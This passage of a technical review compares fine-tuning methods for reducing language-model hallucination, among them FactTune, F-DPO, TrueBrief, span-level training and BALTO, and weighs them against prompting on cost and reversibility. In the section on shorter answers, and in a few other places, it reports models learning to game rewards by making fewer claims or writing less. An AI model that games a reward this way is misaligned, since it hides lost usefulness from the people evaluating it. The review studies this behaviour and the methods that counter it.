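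4. Pair up the answers to each prompt and mark the one with the higher score as preferred.
5. Train the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

Human fact-checkers would have needed about 444 hours to check FactTune's 2,960 training biographies, at a cost of nearly $12,000. This estimate is based on earlier work that Tian and colleagues cite, in which checking one biography took about nine minutes and checking 505 cost about $2,000.

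DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before training. Let p be the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and p₀ the probability from the frozen copy. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l,

m = log[p(w)/p(l)] − log[p₀(w)/p₀(l)]

loss = −log σ(βm), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The margin, m, starts at zero and grows as the model comes to favour w more. The constant β controls how far the model can move from the frozen copy.

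Tian and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on biographies of new people and questions about new medical conditions. FactTune's error rate was 58% lower than Llama 2 Chat's on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions. On both tasks, only the Wikipedia version of FactTune produced more correct statements and fewer incorrect ones than supervised fine-tuning. The other methods, including DoLa and ITI, improved one count at the expense of the other or narrowly missed improving both. FActScore supplied both the training signal and the test scores, so part of the gain may be specific to that metric.

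### F-DPO's flipped labels and larger margin

FactTune builds its own pairs, but most preference data come from people or models that judge general quality. Such judges may prefer a confident claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia to a bare "Canberra". That example comes from Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, whose method, F-DPO, makes two changes to DPO:

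1. **Label flipping.** If the preferred answer contains a hallucination and the rejected one does not, swap them.
2. **A factuality margin.** If the preferred answer is factual and the rejected one is not, replace m in the loss with m − λ. Leave the loss unchanged for all other pairs.

Chaduvula and colleagues set λ to 100, which enlarges the margin. In ordinary DPO, the force pushing two answers apart is proportional to σ(−βm). If β is 0.1, this falls from 0.50 when m is 0 to 0.05 when m is 30, so the pair soon has little effect on the weights. With the larger margin, the force is still above 0.99 when m is 30, so the model keeps learning from the pair long after it starts to favour the factual answer. This may also take the model further from its original behaviour.

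The training data came from Skywork, a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs. GPT-4o mini labelled each answer as factual or hallucinated, and a language model created more hallucinated answers by adding subtle errors to correct ones. The final set had 45,000 pairs, of which 20,000 contained one factual and one hallucinated answer. The labelling prompt also counted vague and incomplete answers as hallucinated, which should discourage a model from avoiding errors by writing less.

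The researchers tested seven open models on held-out prompts from the same data. GPT-4o mini rated factuality from 0 to 10, with any score below 5 counting as a hallucination, and rated helpfulness on the same scale:

| Model | Hallucination: original | DPO | F-DPO | Helpfulness: original | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 7.90 | 8.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | 4.76 | 7.07 |
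| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% | 7.21 | 8.01 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | 5.57 | 7.50 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 4.51 | 6.01 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% | 7.30 | 7.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | 6.79 | 7.23 |

Ordinary DPO increased hallucination on five of the seven models, while F-DPO reduced it on six and made all seven more helpful. Chaduvula and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all models, but Gemma 2 2B hallucinated slightly more after F-DPO than before it. On Qwen3-8B, most of the gain came from the margin. Adding label flipping to DPO lowered the hallucination rate from 30.2% to 28.0%, while adding the margin alone lowered it to 15.0%.

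Qwen3-8B's fivefold improvement is the paper's headline result, but it may not be typical. Before training, this model hallucinated more than twice as often as the older Qwen2-7B, and the judge found nearly half of its answers inadequate. The test set-up may have suited it badly. On AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 requests, its hallucination rate was only 1.7% before training and 3.0% afterwards, while its helpfulness fell from 8.21 to 8.00. The increase in hallucination is about ten answers and could be chance. The other six models' hallucination rates on AlpacaEval changed by two percentage points or less.

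GPT-4o mini's factuality scores also seem to reflect ethics. In both published examples, it gave one answer 1 out of 10 because the answer helped with something illegal or unethical, and it scored F-DPO's more cautious answer much higher. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from refusing harmful requests.

Multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA avoid this problem because they can be scored without a judge. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.5% with F-DPO, but fell to 47.2% with ordinary DPO and to 39.3% with supervised fine-tuning on factually correct answers.

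### Training models to summarise faithfully

In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) used DPO on news summaries. The preferred answer in each pair was a reference summary. They made the rejected answer by replacing names, dates and other entities with false values, then having Llama 3.1 8B paraphrase some of the sentences and add unsupported details.

They trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. GPT-4o checked each atomic statement against the article and rated relevance from 1 to 5:

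| Model size | Statements supported: original | Supervised | DPO | Relevance: original | Supervised | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 72% | 73% | 77% | 3.18 | 3.15 | 3.19 |
| 1.5 billion | 81% | 84% | 86% | 3.71 | 3.63 | 3.81 |
| 3 billion | 91% | 93% | 93% | 4.23 | 4.22 | 4.09 |
| 7 billion | 95% | 96% | 96% | 4.24 | 4.38 | 4.39 |

DPO raised consistency by five points on the two smallest models but by only one on the largest, which had little room to improve. Relevance fell only on the model with 3 billion weights, by less than the scores' standard deviation of about 0.2. Fluency hardly changed. Preference training can therefore make small models more consistent without an obvious loss of relevance or fluency. Lakara and colleagues gave the untrained models a simple instruction to summarise the text in one sentence, and did not test whether a better prompt would have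 achieved the same gains.

The rejected summaries have to resemble the preferred ones, or the model may learn to recognise a style instead of an error. The smallest model reached 77% when Lakara and colleagues swapped entities and paraphrased one sentence, but only 71% when they paraphrased at least half of the summary instead.

Hallucinations in real summaries are often a few words in an otherwise accurate text. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, had four small models summarise news articles and conversations, and used GPT-4o to mark the unsupported words. They then compared three ways of training against the marked tokens, each combined with training on faithful summaries:

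- **Gradient ascent** adds log p to the loss, where p is the probability of a marked token.
- **Unlikelihood training** adds −log(1 − p) instead.
- **Task vector negation** fine-tunes one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones. It adds a share of the first copy's weight changes to the original model and subtracts a share of the second's.

The loss in gradient ascent has no lower limit, a weakness it shares with RCSP's penalty on wrong answers. Reducing a token's probability p from 1% to 0.01% lowers the gradient ascent loss, log p, by 4.6, but lowers the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), by only 0.01. Gradient ascent therefore keeps pushing down tokens that the model would hardly ever produce. With more than a very small weight on the unfaithful examples, it could leave a model unable to write coherent text, whereas unlikelihood training still helped at a weight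 of 0.7.

On the conversations, Llama 3.1 8B had an AlignScore of 0.900 after supervised fine-tuning on faithful summaries alone. Unlikelihood training raised this to 0.918 and task vector negation to 0.928. On the two news datasets, the gains were between 0.013 and 0.029. Huang and colleagues used a system message to instruct every version to write summaries as consistent with the source as possible, but they did not compare prompts. They also did not measure relevance or fluency, so the models may have become more consistent partly by copying more or leaving things out.

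### Shorter answers as a way to avoid penalties

Fine-tuning can make answers less relevant, just as a cautious prompt can. The reinforcement learning method GRPO has a model write several answers to each prompt and scores them. It then makes every token of an above-average answer more likely and every token of a below-average answer less likely. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *BALTO* that this is a poor way to correct hallucinations because most tokens in a flawed answer are fine. In Qwen3-8B's answers to financial questions, under 3% of tokens were hallucinated on average. If a below-average answer of 200 tokens contains five wrong ones, GRPO penalises the other 195 just as much, and the model can learn to avoid penalties by making fewer claims.

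BALTO uses a checking model to find each unsupported claim and mark the smallest part that is wrong, such as the figure in a sentence about falling revenue. Each token then gets a number, called its advantage, that sets how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

- −1 for a hallucinated token
- N⁻/N⁺ for a token in a supported claim
- 0 for any other token

N⁻ and N⁺ are the numbers of hallucinated and supported tokens in the answer. With 3 hallucinated tokens and 60 supported ones, each supported token gets 0.05, so the rewards and penalties cancel out. An answer with no hallucinations gets no reward, so padding answers with safe claims does not increase the reward.

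The table gives results on two tests that supply source documents, RAGTruth and the financial questions. "Consistent" is the share of answers with no unsupported claim. "As many claims" is the share of answers that make at least as many claims as the original model's answer to the same question:

| Model | Training | RAGTruth: consistent | As many claims | Finance: consistent | As many claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
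| Qwen3-8B | None | 40.4% | – | 34.6% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | Supervised | 56.2% | 66.7% | 48.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | DPO | 52.4% | 11.6% | 41.4% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO, yes-or-no reward | 89.8% | 55.6% | 90.2% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | BALTO | 98.4% | 71.1% | 92.5% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 62.2% | – | 57.1% | – |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO, yes-or-no reward | 89.8% | 21.3% | 82.0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | BALTO | 94.0% | 56.7% | 88.7% | 42.1% |

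GRPO made the smaller model much more consistent, but fewer than a quarter of its answers made as many claims as before. BALTO reduced the number of claims less often, but 29% to 58% of its answers still made fewer claims than the original model's.

Li and colleagues multiply the two percentages to get a combined score, counting the original model as 100% informative. The original Qwen3-4B scored higher than the version trained with BALTO, with 62.2 against 53.3 on RAGTruth and 57.1 against 37.3 on the financial questions. However, the measure counts false claims as information, so an answer that only drops one invented figure is rated less informative. The scores therefore don't show how much useful content the training removed.

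Other experiments support the balanced rewards. Without a reward for supported tokens, Qwen3-8B's consistency on the financial questions fell from 92.5% to 78.2%, and the share of answers with as many claims fell from 57.9% to 36.1%. With a fixed reward of 1 for every supported token, 77.4% of answers contained as many claims, but only 49.6% were consistent.

BALTO also depends on a checker that rarely flags accurate text. When the researchers deliberately labelled 20% of the supported tokens as hallucinated, consistency fell to 76.5%. Removing the labels from 20% of the hallucinated tokens lowered it only to 87.5%. In a sample that people reviewed, about 19% of the claims the checker had flagged were not hallucinations. The same checker also graded the final answers, but a different judge, DeepSeek V3.2, preferred BALTO's answers to those of other reinforcement learning methods in 11 of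 12 comparisons.

### Training on unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning a model on correct answers it did not already know can make it less accurate. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked the model each question many times with varied prompts and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned it on sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

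The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, usually after five to ten passes through the data, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and these did little harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all and had become worse at recalling other facts. A simple equation fits the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

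K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. If half of the examples are unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%. Learning the other half as well should lower its score to 36.4%.

The damage was greatest when all the training facts were unknown. After 50 passes, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the test questions it had previously got right every time. Accuracy was highest after training on facts the model had sometimes got right, rather than only on those it had answered most reliably.

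An operator can limit the harm by stopping training early or removing unknown facts from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues left open whether preference training carries the same risk. FactTune and BALTO may carry less of it because they train on answers the model itself wrote.

Later results broadly fit these findings. Xiong and colleagues found that fine-tuning on long documents full of facts lowered closed-book accuracy, while training on lists of numbers did not. Chaduvula and colleagues reported in 2026 that TruthfulQA accuracy fell after supervised training on correct answers. This may have a similar cause, though they did not check which facts the model already knew. *Inside-Out* found that a model can encode an answer it never gives in 1,000 attempts, which complicates the idea of an unknown fact.

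The same sorting of facts can help developers train a model to abstain, by making "I don't know" the target answer only for questions the model gets wrong. The labels apply only to the model the developer tested, so a new model needs new labels.

### Prompts and fine-tuning on the same model

FactTune, F-DPO, TrueBrief, span-level training and BALTO all reduced hallucination, but none of these studies compared its method with an optimised prompt. Their results also can't be compared with those for prompts in other papers, because hallucination rates vary too much between tests. The original Qwen3-8B had a hallucination rate of 1.7% on AlpacaEval and 42.4% on the Skywork prompts, and 65.4% of its financial answers contained an unsupported claim. These differences are larger than the effect of any prompt or training method on most models.

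The few direct comparisons have mixed results. SynTra's learned message beat supervised fine-tuning on Orca but tied with it on Vicuna. Jeong and colleagues got better-grounded summaries from reinforcement learning than from prompting. GEPA's prompts beat reinforcement learning on average, but the tasks did not measure hallucination.

Prompts and fine-tuning can also complement each other, as *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025) reports for a chemistry model. Fine-tuning improved the model substantially, but the size of the improvement depended heavily on the quality of the prompt, and parts of the prompt still mattered after training. Operators who fine-tune should therefore still work on the prompt.

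To measure how far the gains add up, a study needs four versions of the same model: the original, one with an optimised prompt, one with fine-tuning, and one with both. For example, if the original has a consistency of 70, the prompt alone raises it to 76 and fine-tuning alone raises it to 80, then reaching 86 with both would mean that the gains add up fully. Reaching only 81 would mean that fine-tuning had made most of the prompt's contribution unnecessary. Qi and colleagues tested every version except fine-tuning with the original prompt on medical forum answers, so their results can't separate the two effects.

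In a fair study, researchers would also search for a new prompt after fine-tuning, because the best prompt for the original model may not suit the fine-tuned one. They would give both methods the same examples and a similar computing budget.

Fine-tuning has a clearer lead in detecting hallucinations than in preventing them. Lakara and colleagues list results for identifying summaries in RAGTruth that contain hallucinations. GPT-4 Turbo with a prompt had an F1 of 0.47, compared with 0.59 for a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B and 0.67 for a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. The models differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a small fine-tuned model can detect hallucinations better than a much larger model with a prompt.

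### Operating costs

A prompt adds to the cost of every call, while most of the cost of fine-tuning comes before the first one. The table compares the main options:

| Method | Extra tokens per call | When the model changes | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt or suffix | From about ten to several thousand | Test it again, and repeat the search if it works badly | Delete it |
| Soft prompt | One position per vector (10 to 128 in the studies of SynTra and RCSP) | Learn a new one | Delete it |
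| LoRA | None | Train again | Remove the added weights |
| Fine-tuning all weights | None | Train again | Return to a saved copy |

Whether prompt optimisation is cheaper than fine-tuning depends heavily on the prompt's length. At $10 per million input tokens, a 20-token suffix costs $200 per million calls, and a 3,000-token instruction costs $30,000. If fine-tuning costs $6,000 more than searching for a prompt, and calls to the tuned model cost no more per token, fine-tuning becomes cheaper than the long instruction after 200,000 calls, but cheaper than the suffix only after 30 million. An operator with many users should therefore limit the prompt's length during the search.

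A system message comes first and stays the same, so software can store the model's calculations for it and reuse them, but the model must process a suffix placed after the document again on every call. Either usually takes less computation than checking each answer after the model has written it. Shim and colleagues note that retrieval and separate checking models make a system slower and more complex, and may be impractical on small devices.

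Training doesn't always take much more computing than a prompt search. Li and colleagues trained their Qwen models on 16 H20 graphics processors, and each pass through the data took about half an hour, or about eight processor-hours. Preparing the data can take more work. Huang and colleagues, for example, needed GPT-4o to label about 112,000 summaries.

When a better model comes out, an operator can test the old text prompt on it the same day. The prompt may not help, since suffixes transfer unevenly between models, but the test takes little effort. Soft prompts and fine-tuned weights rarely carry over, although the training data sometimes do. TrueBrief's training pairs come from reference summaries, so they suit any model. FactTune's pairs are sampled from one model's answers, so a new model would ideally have its own.

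Switching models can also remove the need for either method. In the tests of BALTO, Claude Opus 4.8 gave consistent answers to 96.8% of the financial questions without special training, compared with 92.5% for the trained Qwen3-8B and 34.6% for Qwen3-8B before that training. However, Claude costs much more to run than a model with 8 billion weights, and some operators cannot send their documents to an outside company.

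Fine-tuning is easier to reverse than it used to be. F-DPO, TrueBrief and the span-level methods all used LoRA, so an operator who stores the added weights separately can remove them to restore the original model. Task vector negation also lets the operator adjust, after training, how much of each set of weight changes to apply.

An operator can undo a harmful change only after noticing the harm. A prompt affects only the calls that include it, whereas new weights affect everything the tuned model does. An operator who fine-tunes a model to summarise reports and also uses it to answer customers has to retest it on both tasks.
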